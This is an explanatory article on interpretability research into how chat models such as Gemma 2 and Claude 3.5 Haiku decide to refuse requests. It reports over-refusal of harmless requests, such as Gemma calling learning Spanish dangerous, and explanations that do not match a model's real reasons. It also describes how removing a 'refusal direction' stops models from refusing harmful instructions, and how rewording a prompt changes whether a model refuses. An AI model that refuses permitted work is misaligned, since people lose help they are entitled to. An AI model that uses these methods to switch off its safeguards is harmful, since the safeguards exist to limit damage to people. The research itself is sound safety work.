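# Features and circuits that lead a language model to refuse

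## How refusal is trained and traced

Refusal is when a chat model declines a request. For example, a typical chat model asked how to make a bomb will reply with something like "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Developers train models to refuse in order to limit the damage people can do with them, but a model may still comply with a dangerous request that is worded innocently. It may also refuse a harmless request because it contains an alarming word, which researchers call over-refusal.

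Since 2024, several research groups have studied the computation inside chat models that leads from a request to a refusal. This work belongs to interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does from its internal workings as well as its inputs and outputs. Much of it uses small open models such as Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic has done similar work on its own Claude 3.5 Haiku. A central question is whether refusal depends on what the user is asking for or on alarming words in the request. A model that reacts to the words will be easy to fool by rewording a harmful request, and it will keep refusing harmless ones, such as how to kill weeds.

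### Training a model to refuse

During pretraining, an automatic procedure adjusts a language model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model assigns high probability to the words that come next in a passage. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it does not consistently answer questions, let alone refuse them. The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a much smaller set of examples of how an assistant should behave. Safety fine-tuning is the part of this training that deals with harmful requests.

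*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained its models to refuse. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, the examples also contained written-out reasoning that referred to a safety policy. This kind of refusal training treats each prompt as either safe, in which case the model should comply in full, or unsafe, in which case it should decline.

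Nobody in this process specifies how the model should tell safe prompts from unsafe ones. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) states more generally that developers do not program language models directly, and that the strategies models learn in training "arrive inscrutable to us". Training rewards the right outcome on the training prompts, however the model reaches it. Suppose every training prompt containing the word "bomb" were harmful. A model that refused whenever the word appeared would then score just as well as a model that considered the whole request, and nobody could tell the two apart from their answers to similar prompts.

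OpenAI changed its approach for GPT-5 in August 2025, introducing a method that Yuan and colleagues call safe-completions. The training score multiplies a rating of the answer's helpfulness by a rating of its safety, each between 0 and 1, so the model can earn credit for a careful partial answer. Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku date from 2024, before this change, and researchers have mostly traced plain refusal in them.

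### From prompt to reply

A model works on tokens, which are short chunks of text such as a common word or part of a rare one. It turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a series of layers. The two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 has 26 layers and the nine-billion version has 42. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between token positions, so the vector for the word "it" can include information about what "it" refers to. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately.

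Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something and adds it on. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, write the two steps for layer *l* as

$$z'^{\,l} = z^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attention}^l(z^{l-1}), \qquad z^l = z'^{\,l} + \mathrm{MLP}^l(z'^{\,l}),$$

where *z* is the running total. Researchers call this total the residual stream. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe it as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones, and that is convenient for anyone who studies refusal. If an early layer picks out something dangerous in a request and a late layer produces the refusal, the information has to travel through the residual stream, where a researcher can measure it or tamper with it.

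After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, adds one token to the text, and repeats the process. Attention lets a position draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. In "How do I kill a Linux process?", the vector at "kill" therefore contains no information about "Linux", and the model can take the rest of the sentence into account only at later positions.

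That makes the end of the prompt especially important. A chat model receives the whole conversation as a single string, in which a chat template uses special tokens to mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's begins. The few tokens between the user's last word and the first word of the reply are the same in every conversation, but the model's vectors at those positions differ because attention has added information about the request. These are the first positions at which the model could have processed the whole request, and much refusal research focuses on them. The first token of the reply often shows whether the model will refuse. Yeo and colleagues contrast "I", as in "I am sorry", with "Here", as in "Here are the steps".

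### Features and sparse autoencoders

A list of a few thousand numbers means nothing to a human reader. Interpretability research leans on a hypothesis with a good deal of evidence behind it, namely that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. Moving a vector along one direction makes it more about Paris, and along another more about fraud. A direction that tends to be active for one recognisable concept is a feature. (Lieberum and colleagues say "latent" for the directions that a tool has learned, and keep "feature" for the concepts that the model supposedly represents.)

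Single neurons make poor units of analysis, though they would be simpler to study. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so a single neuron helps represent many concepts.

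The usual tool for pulling the concepts apart is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on a large store of the model's activations. Given an activation *x*, the SAE computes a strength *f* for each feature and rewrites *x* as a sum:

$$x = b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_M d_M + \varepsilon.$$

The *d*'s are the feature directions, which stay the same for every input and together make up the dictionary. The term *b* is a fixed offset, and ε is the error, the part of *x* that the dictionary fails to reproduce. The dictionary is large, with between about 16,000 and a million entries in Gemma Scope, yet on any one token nearly all the strengths are zero. To get this result Lieberum and colleagues trained their SAEs to minimise

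$$\|\varepsilon\|^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of active features}),$$

so that the network pays for an inaccurate description and also for a long-winded one. The number λ sets the price of each extra feature.

In a toy example with invented numbers, the activation is *x* = (1.3, 1.6), the offset is zero, and the dictionary holds three features: "weapons" with direction (1, 0), "household chemicals" with (0, 1), and "fireworks" with (0.6, 0.8). Describing *x* as 1.3 of weapons plus 1.6 of household chemicals is exact and uses two active features, so the loss is 2λ. Describing it as 2 of fireworks gives (1.2, 1.6), which leaves an error of (0.1, 0) and a loss of 0.01 + λ. If λ is above 0.01, the fireworks description has the lower loss, and a researcher who looks at the features will see a prompt about fireworks. With a smaller λ, she would have seen weapons and chemicals, although nothing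 in the model had changed. The example also shows superposition, because three directions fit into two dimensions only by overlapping.

A person, or often another language model, later gives a feature a label such as "weapons" by summarizing the texts on which it is most active. The label is therefore a guess about what the feature represents.

Training SAEs is expensive, so much of the work on refusal uses SAEs released by large laboratories. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features, many of which probably overlap. Its successor covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, as *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) notes. DeepMind trained most of the SAEs in Gemma Scope on pretrained models rather than their chat versions, but Yeo and colleagues apply the collection to a chat model and report checks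 that it carries over. Anthropic's work on Claude uses a relative of the SAE called the cross-layer transcoder, and shows the features active on one prompt in a diagram called an attribution graph.

### Steering and ablation

If a weapons feature is active on a prompt, then information about weapons is present in the model at that point, but later parts of the model may not use it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives each feature two scores to distinguish presence from use. The input score measures how well the tokens that activate a feature match the tokens its direction stands for. The output score measures how much those tokens gain in the model's output when a researcher amplifies the feature.

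One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model is strongly active on the word "primary" and has a high input score (0.82) but an output score close to zero. Amplifying it moderately had no useful effect on a sentence about what a woman saw. Amplifying it a lot made the model output "school school school", as though the previous word were "primary". Amplifying a feature in layer 22, with an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, produced fluent sentences that mentioned hair. In a sample of 100 features per layer, Arad and colleagues found high input scores in the first half of the model, high output scores in the last third, and low scores of both kinds in between.

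So researchers intervene. Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream,

$$h' = h + \alpha d,$$

where *h* is the original vector and α the strength, a common form that *Qwen-Scope* (2026) also uses. If the model now refuses a request that it would otherwise have carried out, the feature is enough to cause refusal, at least at that strength. Ablation asks whether refusal needs the feature: the researcher removes or suppresses it and checks whether the refusal goes away.

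Steering and ablation can both give misleading results. A large α can push activations to values that no real text produces, so the model's response is weak evidence of how it handles ordinary prompts. If ablating a feature changes nothing, the feature may play no role, or other features may do the same job. A feature can also pass one test and fail the other. For example, amplifying it may be enough to cause refusal even if it plays no part when the model refuses ordinary prompts.

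Activation patching is a gentler intervention because it uses only values that the model has produced. Yeo and colleagues illustrate it with a request for the steps to build a bomb and a matching request about a cake. The researcher copies activations from the cake run into the bomb run, one place at a time, and checks whether the model becomes less likely to start its reply with "I", as a refusal would, and more likely to start with "Here". If a swap changes these probabilities a lot, the activation it replaced mattered for the refusal.

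### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported that a single direction mediates refusal, and much of the later tracing starts from this finding. They had first looked for a refusal circuit, component by component. According to their April 2024 preview post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, this gave them a rough outline but little insight. In hindsight they thought this made some sense, since fine-tuning may mostly make small adjustments to mechanisms that pretraining has already built. They then studied features, a level above components.

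They used the difference-of-means method. They averaged the residual stream near the end of the prompt over a batch of harmful instructions, did the same for a batch of harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. Averaging mostly removes what is specific to any single instruction, leaving a direction along which the two batches differ.

When the team removed this direction, the models no longer refused harmful instructions. The preview post describes a test on 100 such instructions in ten categories, including fraud, malware and physical harm. When the team added the direction, the models refused harmless instructions, tested on a set of 128. Both results held in 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. In the terms of the previous section, the direction was both needed for refusal and enough to cause it. Earlier work had already induced refusals by adding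 a direction, and the team called that part of their result unsurprising. The removal result is more informative because fraud and physical harm have little in common as subjects, and it was not obvious that refusals of both would depend on the same direction.

Later models do not all show this single-direction pattern. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that no single direction removes refusal in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) finds different directions for different categories of refusal. The 2024 team had not been certain that the pattern would hold in larger models or with other ways of fine-tuning.

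They were equally careful about what the direction means, calling "refusal direction" a name of convenience and writing that it might represent harm, danger, or nothing a human could interpret. (Work that *Minionese* (2026) reviews has since separated a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction.) They also said they did not fully understand how the direction "gets computed from harmful input text".

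The second gap is large because the 2024 experiments could not distinguish between chat models that compute the direction in different ways. Suppose one model computes it by checking the prompt against a list of words, and another by working out what the user could do with the answer. On plainly harmful and plainly harmless instructions, the direction would be active in the same cases in both models. Removing it would stop refusal in both, and adding it would cause refusal in both. Telling the models apart requires examining upstream features, which are features in earlier layers or positions that change how strongly the model signals refusal later on. It also requires prompts on which a word list and an understanding of the request would give different results.

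### Weighing a request and matching its words

In keyword matching, the model refuses whenever certain words appear, whatever the user is asking. In contextual weighing, the effect of those words depends on the rest of the request, and the model combines reasons for and against complying.

There is a possibility in the middle which is easy to overlook. A model might have features for concepts, which is already better than a list of words, and then just add them up:

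$$R = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_k f_k,$$

with a refusal whenever *R* passes some threshold. Here each *f* is the strength of a concept such as poison or fiction, and each *w* is a fixed weight, positive if the concept counts towards refusal and negative if it counts towards complying. Such a model would cope with synonyms and translations. It would let people kill Linux processes, provided that its violence feature stayed inactive on them. Much of the time it would look thoughtful. Yet it never considers the request as a whole. Suppose a nurse asks what dose of a painkiller is dangerous so that she can stay below it, and another nurse asks so that she can go above it. Medicine, dosage, danger and nursing are present to the same degree in both questions, and the sum comes out the same. Telling the questions apart requires something that depends on how the concepts fit together.

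In the formula, contextual weighing means that the weights are not fixed, so a concept's contribution depends on which others are present and how they relate. In practice, this can be hard to distinguish from simply adding up cues. An earlier layer may combine danger and purpose into a single feature for a request to do harm, and the last step before the refusal can then be a plain sum over a few such features. A researcher who examined only the last step would report that the model adds up cues, missing the weighing that took place in earlier layers.

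Four tests help to sort out these possibilities, and a model can pass some of them and fail others.

To test whether a word affects refusal differently in different requests, researchers can keep the word and change the text around it. If the model matches keywords, the word should push equally towards refusal each time. The test has to measure the word's own contribution, because the surrounding words alone can change the outcome. For example, a model that adds up cues could refuse a question about killing a neighbour and answer one about killing a process, even though "kill" contributes the same amount to both.

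If a model weighs reasons for and against refusing, some features should push it towards complying, whereas matching against a list of forbidden words would involve only features that push towards refusal. Anthropic found features that counteract a different kind of refusal in Claude, where the model declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge. Claude declines by default, but when a question concerns someone well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a feature for known entities inhibits the default and Claude answers. For the unknown "Michael Batkin", the default remains in place. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude claimed quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. This does not show that requests for dangerous help also activate features that counteract refusal. If they do, that is evidence against keyword matching but not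 against the additive model, since a sum can have negative terms.

A model may infer something that a request implies before refusing it. An Anthropic experiment on a factual question shows how to test for such an intermediate step. When Claude is asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, it answers "Austin", and features for Texas become active along the way, although the question never mentions Texas. The researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones and the answer changed to "Sacramento", so the answer depended on the intermediate step. In a refusal, the equivalent would be a feature for something the request implies without mentioning it, and changing that feature should change whether the model refuses. A positive result would be hard to explain by keyword matching, because the request doesn't contain a word for the concept that affected the outcome. A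 negative result would be weaker evidence, because Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

If rewording a prompt without changing its meaning changes whether a model refuses, something besides the meaning affects refusal. Yuan and colleagues give two prompts that ask for the same information about setting off a pyrotechnic material. o3 fully answered the first, a terse technical question, but flatly refused the second, which opened with "Tell me how". Nearly all the technical terms occur in both prompts, so a list of alarming technical terms would not explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues blame a training method that centres on the intent a prompt implies. However, blunt phrasing may be some evidence of intent, in which case the two prompts do not mean quite the same thing. This makes the test awkward to run, because it is hard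 to find two wordings of a delicate request that sound equally innocent.

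## A request about hugging in Gemma-2-2B

Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, studied how a model computes the refusal direction from a request, a question that Arditi and colleagues had left open. They used the two-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. The study began as a two-week sprint in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and uses only three prompts.

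They picture refusal as happening in three stages. In the early and middle layers, the model computes whether to refuse. In the middle layers, it writes the result to the residual stream along the refusal direction, and attention spreads this signal across token positions. Later layers read the signal and produce a refusal if it is strong. The 2024 experiments dealt mostly with the second stage, and the new study deals with the first.

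### The refusal gradient

They first needed a single number for how strongly the model signals refusal. They took the residual stream after layer 15 at the last token of the prompt, just before the reply begins, and measured how far it extends along the refusal direction *r*:

$$R = r \cdot h^{15}_{\text{last}}.$$

The model computes *R* from its activations in earlier layers. Lee and colleagues used the gradient of *R* to measure how it would respond to a small change in the layer 5 activation *x* at each token position *t*. This gradient, which they call the refusal gradient, is a vector with one entry for every number in the activation. Each entry gives the rate at which *R* changes as that number increases.

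On its own, the gradient is one more unreadable list of numbers. To interpret it, they took its dot product with the direction *d* of each feature in the layer-5 SAE and added up the results over all the tokens of the prompt:

$$S_i = \sum_t d_i \cdot \nabla_{x_t} R.$$

A feature has a positive score if adding a little of it at every token would strengthen the refusal signal, and a negative score if that would weaken the signal.

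As an invented example, suppose each activation had two numbers and the prompt had two tokens, with gradients (0.3, −0.2) and (0.2, −0.1). The gradients add up to (0.5, −0.3). A "sexual content" feature with direction (1, 0) then scores 0.5, and a "greeting" feature with direction (0, 1) scores −0.3. A third feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.30 − 0.24 = 0.06, so adding it would barely change *R*. Adding 10 units of sexual content at both tokens should raise *R* by about 5. This prediction is rough because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and 10 units may not be small.

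The score ignores whether a feature is active on the prompt. Anthropic researchers had earlier used a related score, which multiplies the dot product by the feature's activation, to find the features that link athletes to their sports. In the example, suppose that the greeting feature has an activation of 2 at both tokens and the sexual content feature has an activation of zero. The Anthropic score would be −0.6 for greeting and zero for sexual content, while Lee and colleagues' score ranks sexual content first. Their score suits a search for what would make the model refuse, but it is a poor guide to which features affected the model's answer.

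### Three borderline requests

Lee and colleagues wrote three prompts that they expected to be near the border between compliance and refusal. The first was "Develop a strategy for hugging a person". The other two were requests for how to run a wet-lab experiment on the effect of a new bacterium and how to get a client to transfer money as payment for a service. Gemma answered all three. Its hugging strategy covered how well the two people know each other and how customs differ between cultures.

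For the hugging request, the highest-scoring features were sexual content, sexual violence, domination, "pursue" and military attack, which all scored well above the rest of the dictionary. For the bacterium request, the top five included death, infectious disease, medicine and apocalypse. For the payment request, they included danger, scams, hiding and fakes. Most of these labels come from automatic descriptions on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features, and may be inaccurate. For example, the automatic description of the "death" feature concerns protests and law enforcement, but Lee and colleagues renamed it after looking at the tokens on which it is most active.

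They could not interpret one of the bacterium features. A reader who looked through its examples suggested in the comments that it represents a complicated process that ends very badly, such as poisoning or abuse, and Arditi thought this seemed right. If so, the feature represents something much more abstract than an alarming word.

High scores only predict an effect, so the team tested the features by steering. They added one feature at a time to the prompt tokens in layer 5, normally at the highest strength Neuronpedia records for it. They did not steer the reply tokens, so the added feature could affect the reply only by changing how the model represented the request. They published the answers for nine features.

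| Request | Feature added | Reason in the model's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging a person | Sexual content | Sexually explicit content is against its guidelines |
| | Sexual violence | It will not help with hugging someone "in a harmful way" |
| | Domination | Hugging without consent is physical assault |
| Testing a bacterium | Death | Mistakes can lead to infection and death |
| | Infectious disease | The experiment may involve a dangerous pathogen |
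| | Apocalypse (1.5 times the usual strength) | Creating a deadly pathogen would be bioterrorism |
| Getting a client to pay | Scam | Scamming people is illegal and harmful |
| | Hiding | Concealing where money comes from is often illegal |
| | Fake | Getting money under false pretences is a crime |

In several of these replies, the model seems to be answering a different question. With the scam feature added, it declined to explain how to scam people, though nobody had asked it to. Steering had much the same effect as rewriting the prompt would have had. The text of the prompts stayed the same, so a list of forbidden words could not have produced these refusals. But the researchers supplied the idea of a scam themselves, so the experiment does not show that Gemma would ever infer one from a request about payment.

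For comparison, the team also steered with the refusal direction alone. This direction was the same for all three requests and contained nothing specific to hugging or money, yet the model still gave reasons that fit each request. It mentioned consent for the hug and possible fraud or extortion for the payment. For the bacterium it warned of serious infections, which is nearly what it wrote with the death feature, so the death result is weak evidence that the added concept shaped the reply. The sexual-content and hiding results are stronger evidence, because the model did not mention pornography or concealed money under the refusal direction alone.

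### Does the effect of a feature depend on the request?

The three lists of top features have no member in common. This is evidence against the simplest additive model, in which refusal is a sum of concept strengths with fixed weights. In that model, a small increase in the scam feature would raise *R* by the same amount per token in any request, and the features would rank in the same order for every prompt. In Gemma the order changed with the prompt, so the effect of a layer-5 feature on the refusal signal depends to some extent on what else the prompt contains.

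A slightly more complicated sum could produce the same result. Suppose each concept counts towards refusal only once its strength passes its own threshold. A request about a client transferring money might bring the scam concept close to its threshold and leave sexual content far below. Slightly strengthening the scam concept would then raise *R*, but slightly strengthening sexual content would not. Each concept would still contribute to refusal separately, regardless of how the concepts fit together.

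On the hugging prompt, Lee and colleagues compared the top three features with randomly chosen ones. The top three raised *R* a great deal, most of all at strengths of about 10 to 30, which is around their maximum on ordinary text. The random features had a smaller effect. This confirms that the gradient finds features that matter for refusal, but a random feature will usually have nothing to do with harm, so the comparison cannot show whether any harm feature would have worked as well. It would help to know what happens when the scam feature is added to the hugging request. If Gemma refused just as readily, the fit between features and prompts would matter less than it appears to.

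Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, came closer to that test in the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They picked the 250 features in layer 20 whose activity differed most between harmful and ordinary prompts. Only three of the 15 top-ranked features had labels directly about harm. They then set all 250 to their average strength on harmful prompts while the model processed 50 ordinary questions. The model refused eight of the questions, and in one case called learning Spanish "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". Random features produced no refusals in 150 trials. So features associated with harm can sometimes cause a refusal even when the request has no connection with harm. The model did not refuse the other 42 questions, perhaps because the request matters too or because the intervention was crude.

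The request may also affect whether other models refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that pushing harmless instructions along a direction for harmfulness did not always make Llama and Qwen models refuse. The researchers speculate that the harmfulness signal may feed into the model's reasoning about refusal without always determining the outcome.

### Features that push against refusal

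The features with the lowest scores on the hugging prompt were for social gestures, farewells, receiving visitors, greetings and software notifications. All but the last fit an innocent hug. Lee and colleagues interpret such features as concepts that make the request look harmless. If they are right, Gemma has features that favour complying, which is evidence against the idea that it refuses by matching keywords.

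The evidence for this is weaker than for the harm features because it consists only of the scores. Lee and colleagues report no steering with the negative features, and steering on the hugging prompt would have shown little, since Gemma already complies with it. A better test would be to add the social-gesture feature to a request that Gemma refuses and see whether it then complies. Another would be to remove the feature from the hugging request, if it is active there, and see whether Gemma then refuses.

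Negative scores also need cautious interpretation because feature directions overlap. A feature can score negatively merely because it points away from a harm feature. In the invented example, a feature with direction (−0.8, 0.6) would score −0.40 − 0.18 = −0.58, mostly because it points away from sexual content. Adding this feature would largely subtract sexual content. The farewell feature might likewise weaken a reason to refuse rather than supply a reason to comply, and its score could be the same in either case.

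### Requests that the model refuses anyway

Gemma complied with all three requests, so none of the features in the table caused a refusal until the researchers added them. Lee and colleagues describe sexual content as the most influential feature in determining the model's refusal behaviour on the hugging prompt, but their results show only that it would be the most effective feature to add. When Gemma refuses a request for bomb-making instructions, the cause may be features like these or something else.

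Lee and colleagues suspect that computing the gradient on prompts the model already refuses would not work well, because *R* would be saturated. Suppose *R* cannot rise above 10, and the weapons feature is more than active enough on a bomb request to bring *R* to that limit. A small change in the feature would then leave *R* at 10, so the gradient and the feature's score would both be zero, even though removing the feature completely might end the refusal. Ablating whole features would avoid this problem, but the study includes no such ablations.

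When a reader asked how selectively the prompts had been chosen, Arditi replied that they were "very cherry-picked". He thought the method works for borderline prompts, which a nudge in one conceptual direction can turn into refusals, but that even there it is sensitive to phrasing. He did not expect it to yield very interpretable features for less borderline prompts. He suggested that an unusually large refusal gradient might help identify borderline prompts, but the team had not checked this across a wide range of prompts.

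Two choices in the method add to the uncertainty. Lee and colleagues picked layer 5 arbitrarily, wanting a layer that was neither too early nor too close to layer 15. They also summed the gradient over all tokens, which can hide the contribution of individual words. A feature that raised *R* at "hugging" and lowered it equally at "strategy" would score zero, even though it would be especially interesting because its effect would depend on where in the request it appeared.

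Nobody seems to have repeated the gradient analysis on a large set of prompts. Yeo and colleagues, who cite it, looked for refusal features on a larger scale but by a different method. The nearest follow-up may be *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), which covers eleven categories of refusal. In Gemma and Llama models, Joad and colleagues found that their selected features caused refusals much more effectively than random ones. However, they selected features at the token just before the reply, where they expected to find the model's commitment to answer or refuse, so the features are less informative about the earlier concepts that led to this commitment.

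### Stated reasons and causes

Gemma's stated reason for declining to help with a hug is that it will not produce sexual content, but this may not be why it refused. In the comments on the study, a reader objected that language models seem to generate justifications after the response has already been determined. The reader cited the absurd reasons a model produced for not explaining how to make a teddy bear after researchers had steered it into refusing. On this view, the text of a refusal is at best circumstantial evidence of its cause, and the gradient shows that a feature matters.

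Arditi agreed that models often give coherent reasons that have little connection to the real cause. But he pointed out that in this case the reasons did seem to correspond to the particular features the team had added.

That correspondence does not show that the stated reason was the cause of the decision, because the added feature could have affected the explanation separately. Steering changed the vectors at the prompt tokens, and the model keeps using those vectors as it writes. A scam feature there could therefore bring scams into the explanation even if it had played no part in the decision. Comparison with the unsteered runs shows that the feature did change the decision in these nine replies, but for an ordinary refusal, there is no such comparison to test the stated reason.

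Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) note in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that a chat model that does not write out its reasoning must decide whether to refuse before the first token of its reply. Any explanation comes after the decision, which is a reason to doubt it. The explanation may still be accurate if the concept that caused the decision also shapes the explanation, but this is not guaranteed.

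Khindkar and Povarova changed the model's stated reason for refusing while mostly preserving its decision to refuse. They asked the nine-billion-parameter Gemma about its hidden instructions, which it normally won't reveal, and added a direction for harmful content. Words and phrases typical of safety refusals rose from about 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.1 to 2.2 for random directions, and the refusal rate stayed above 80%. When asked for its exact system prompt, the model originally called the information confidential, but after the intervention it claimed that revealing the prompt would be "irresponsible and harmful". A similar intervention at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B raised the count from 1.7 to 6.4. Each experiment used only ten prompts, and the word list included stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the increase reflects a more formulaic style.

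Joad and colleagues found the same kind of effect with harmful requests, testing 25 for each direction. When they steered the nine-billion-parameter Gemma along a direction derived from requests that treat the model as a human being, all of its refusals cited its own nature or lack of ability. With a general safety direction, all of them cited harm, law or ethics. One direction led a model to decline a question about stealing from an old lady on the grounds that it has no body. The pattern was less clear elsewhere, and in Llama 3 and Qwen safety remained the most common reason even with the direction derived from requests that treat the model as human. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also reports that different refusal directions lead to different rationales.

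Explanations can go wrong in much the same way outside refusal. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers steered models towards wrong answers. The models then wrote reasoning that included made-up support for the answer or did not logically lead to it.

Reasoning models, unlike Gemma 2, write a chain of thought before they reply. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied four open reasoning models and found that holding the chain of thought constant made the final decision much less variable. In models trained to imitate another reasoning model, small differences in the opening sentence of the chain could fully determine whether the model refused. Written reasons can therefore help cause a refusal in reasoning models, whereas the explanations in Gemma 2's replies come too late to affect how the reply begins.

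## An advertisement for bleach and ammonia in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lee and colleagues had to add a feature before Gemma refused any of their three requests. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces a refusal that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, gives without an added feature. Haiku declines to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce chloramine, a toxic gas, when mixed. It will write an advertisement for either product on its own, so neither the word "bleach" nor the word "ammonia" is enough to trigger a refusal.

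### A stand-in for the MLPs

An SAE describes the residual stream at one point in the model but does not explain how the model gets from there to the next point, because the MLP in between has neurons that are hard to interpret. A researcher might find a weapons feature in an early layer and a refusal feature in a later one without knowing how the first led to the second. Transcoders help with this. Like an SAE, a transcoder is a large dictionary of features, but researchers train it to predict the MLP's output from its input.

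Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the version that Anthropic used, the cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. The strengths of the features in layer ℓ are

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right),$$

where *x* is the residual stream and each row of the matrix *W*<sub>enc</sub> is the direction to which one feature responds. JumpReLU sets a strength to zero if it is below a threshold and otherwise leaves it alone. The predicted MLP output is then a sum of what the features in this layer and all earlier layers write there:

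$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

As with an SAE, training penalises both inaccurate predictions and the use of many features at once.

Results are easier to read when features can write to several layers, because a model often strengthens the same concept in layer after layer. When Ameisen and colleagues used a separate transcoder for each layer, a prompt about Copenhagen produced a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them all to features in layer 1. But the model itself may have gone through all the steps that the shorter path leaves out.

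The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%, so it misses a sizeable part of what the MLPs do.

### How an attribution graph works

To study one prompt, the researchers build a copy of the model in which transcoder features replace the MLPs. They add the transcoder's errors back in so that the copy exactly matches Haiku's output on that prompt. They also freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each position draws on every earlier one, and the numbers by which the model rescales its vectors. Both keep their values from Haiku's own run.

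With all of this fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple multiplication. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where *a* is the activation of the source and *w* is the effect of one unit of the source on the target's input. The value of *w* adds up all the direct routes between the two features, through the residual stream and through the frozen attention. The target's input is the sum of its incoming edges, and the target becomes active if this sum passes its threshold. The attribution graph is the network of these edges. Besides features, it contains nodes for the tokens of the prompt, the possible next tokens and the transcoder's errors.

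An edge is zero unless its source is active, unlike Lee and colleagues' score, so the graph describes what contributed on this prompt. The graph also avoids the saturation problem their score has on requests the model already refuses, because an edge measures how much the source contributes to the target's input, even if the target would have been active without it.

To illustrate one path with invented numbers, suppose a feature for the danger of mixing cleaning products has a threshold of 3 and receives input from three other features.

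| Source feature | Activation | Effect per unit | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleach | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Ammonia | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Cleaning | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The edges add up to 4.6, which is above the threshold, so the danger feature is active at 4.6. Each unit of its activation adds 0.5 to the input of a harmful-request feature, giving an edge of 2.3. Features that detect a conversation between a user and an assistant add another 1.5. The total is above the harmful-request feature's threshold of 2, so that feature is active at 3.8. If each unit of its activation adds 0.5 to the score of the token "I", it raises the score by 1.9, which makes the model more likely to start its reply with "I". One path through this graph runs from bleach to danger to harmful request to "I".

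If the user mentions only ammonia, the danger feature receives an input of 2.6 and stays inactive. The harmful-request feature then receives only 1.5, which is below its threshold, and nothing pushes the model towards "I". The same happens with bleach alone. In this example, bleach affects the refusal only when ammonia is also present, but a reader of the full request's graph could easily miss this. Bleach supplies only 2.0 of the danger feature's 4.6, yet removing bleach would switch the feature off completely. Researchers therefore still have to ablate a feature to find out what depends on it.

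Real graphs are much bigger and can have millions of edges for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues prune them by keeping the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and reduces the share of the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so the researchers group similar features by hand and draw a simplified diagram of the groups. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the grouping is subjective and probably loses information.

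### From the request to the word "I"

Each attribution graph explains a single output token, so Lindsey and colleagues needed one token to represent the whole refusal. Anthropic trained Claude to begin its refusals with "I apologize", and an advertisement would normally begin some other way. They therefore traced back from the "I" at the start of Haiku's reply, which they called a good proxy for the initial decision to refuse. However, a graph for "I" cannot explain a refusal that comes after the model has started writing the advertisement.

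The graph starts with features for words in the request, such as "clean", "bleach" and "ammonia", and features for a human's request to an assistant. A later group of features represents the dangers of mixing bleach with ammonia and related household products such as vinegar. The request never mentions danger, so the model must have supplied this concept.

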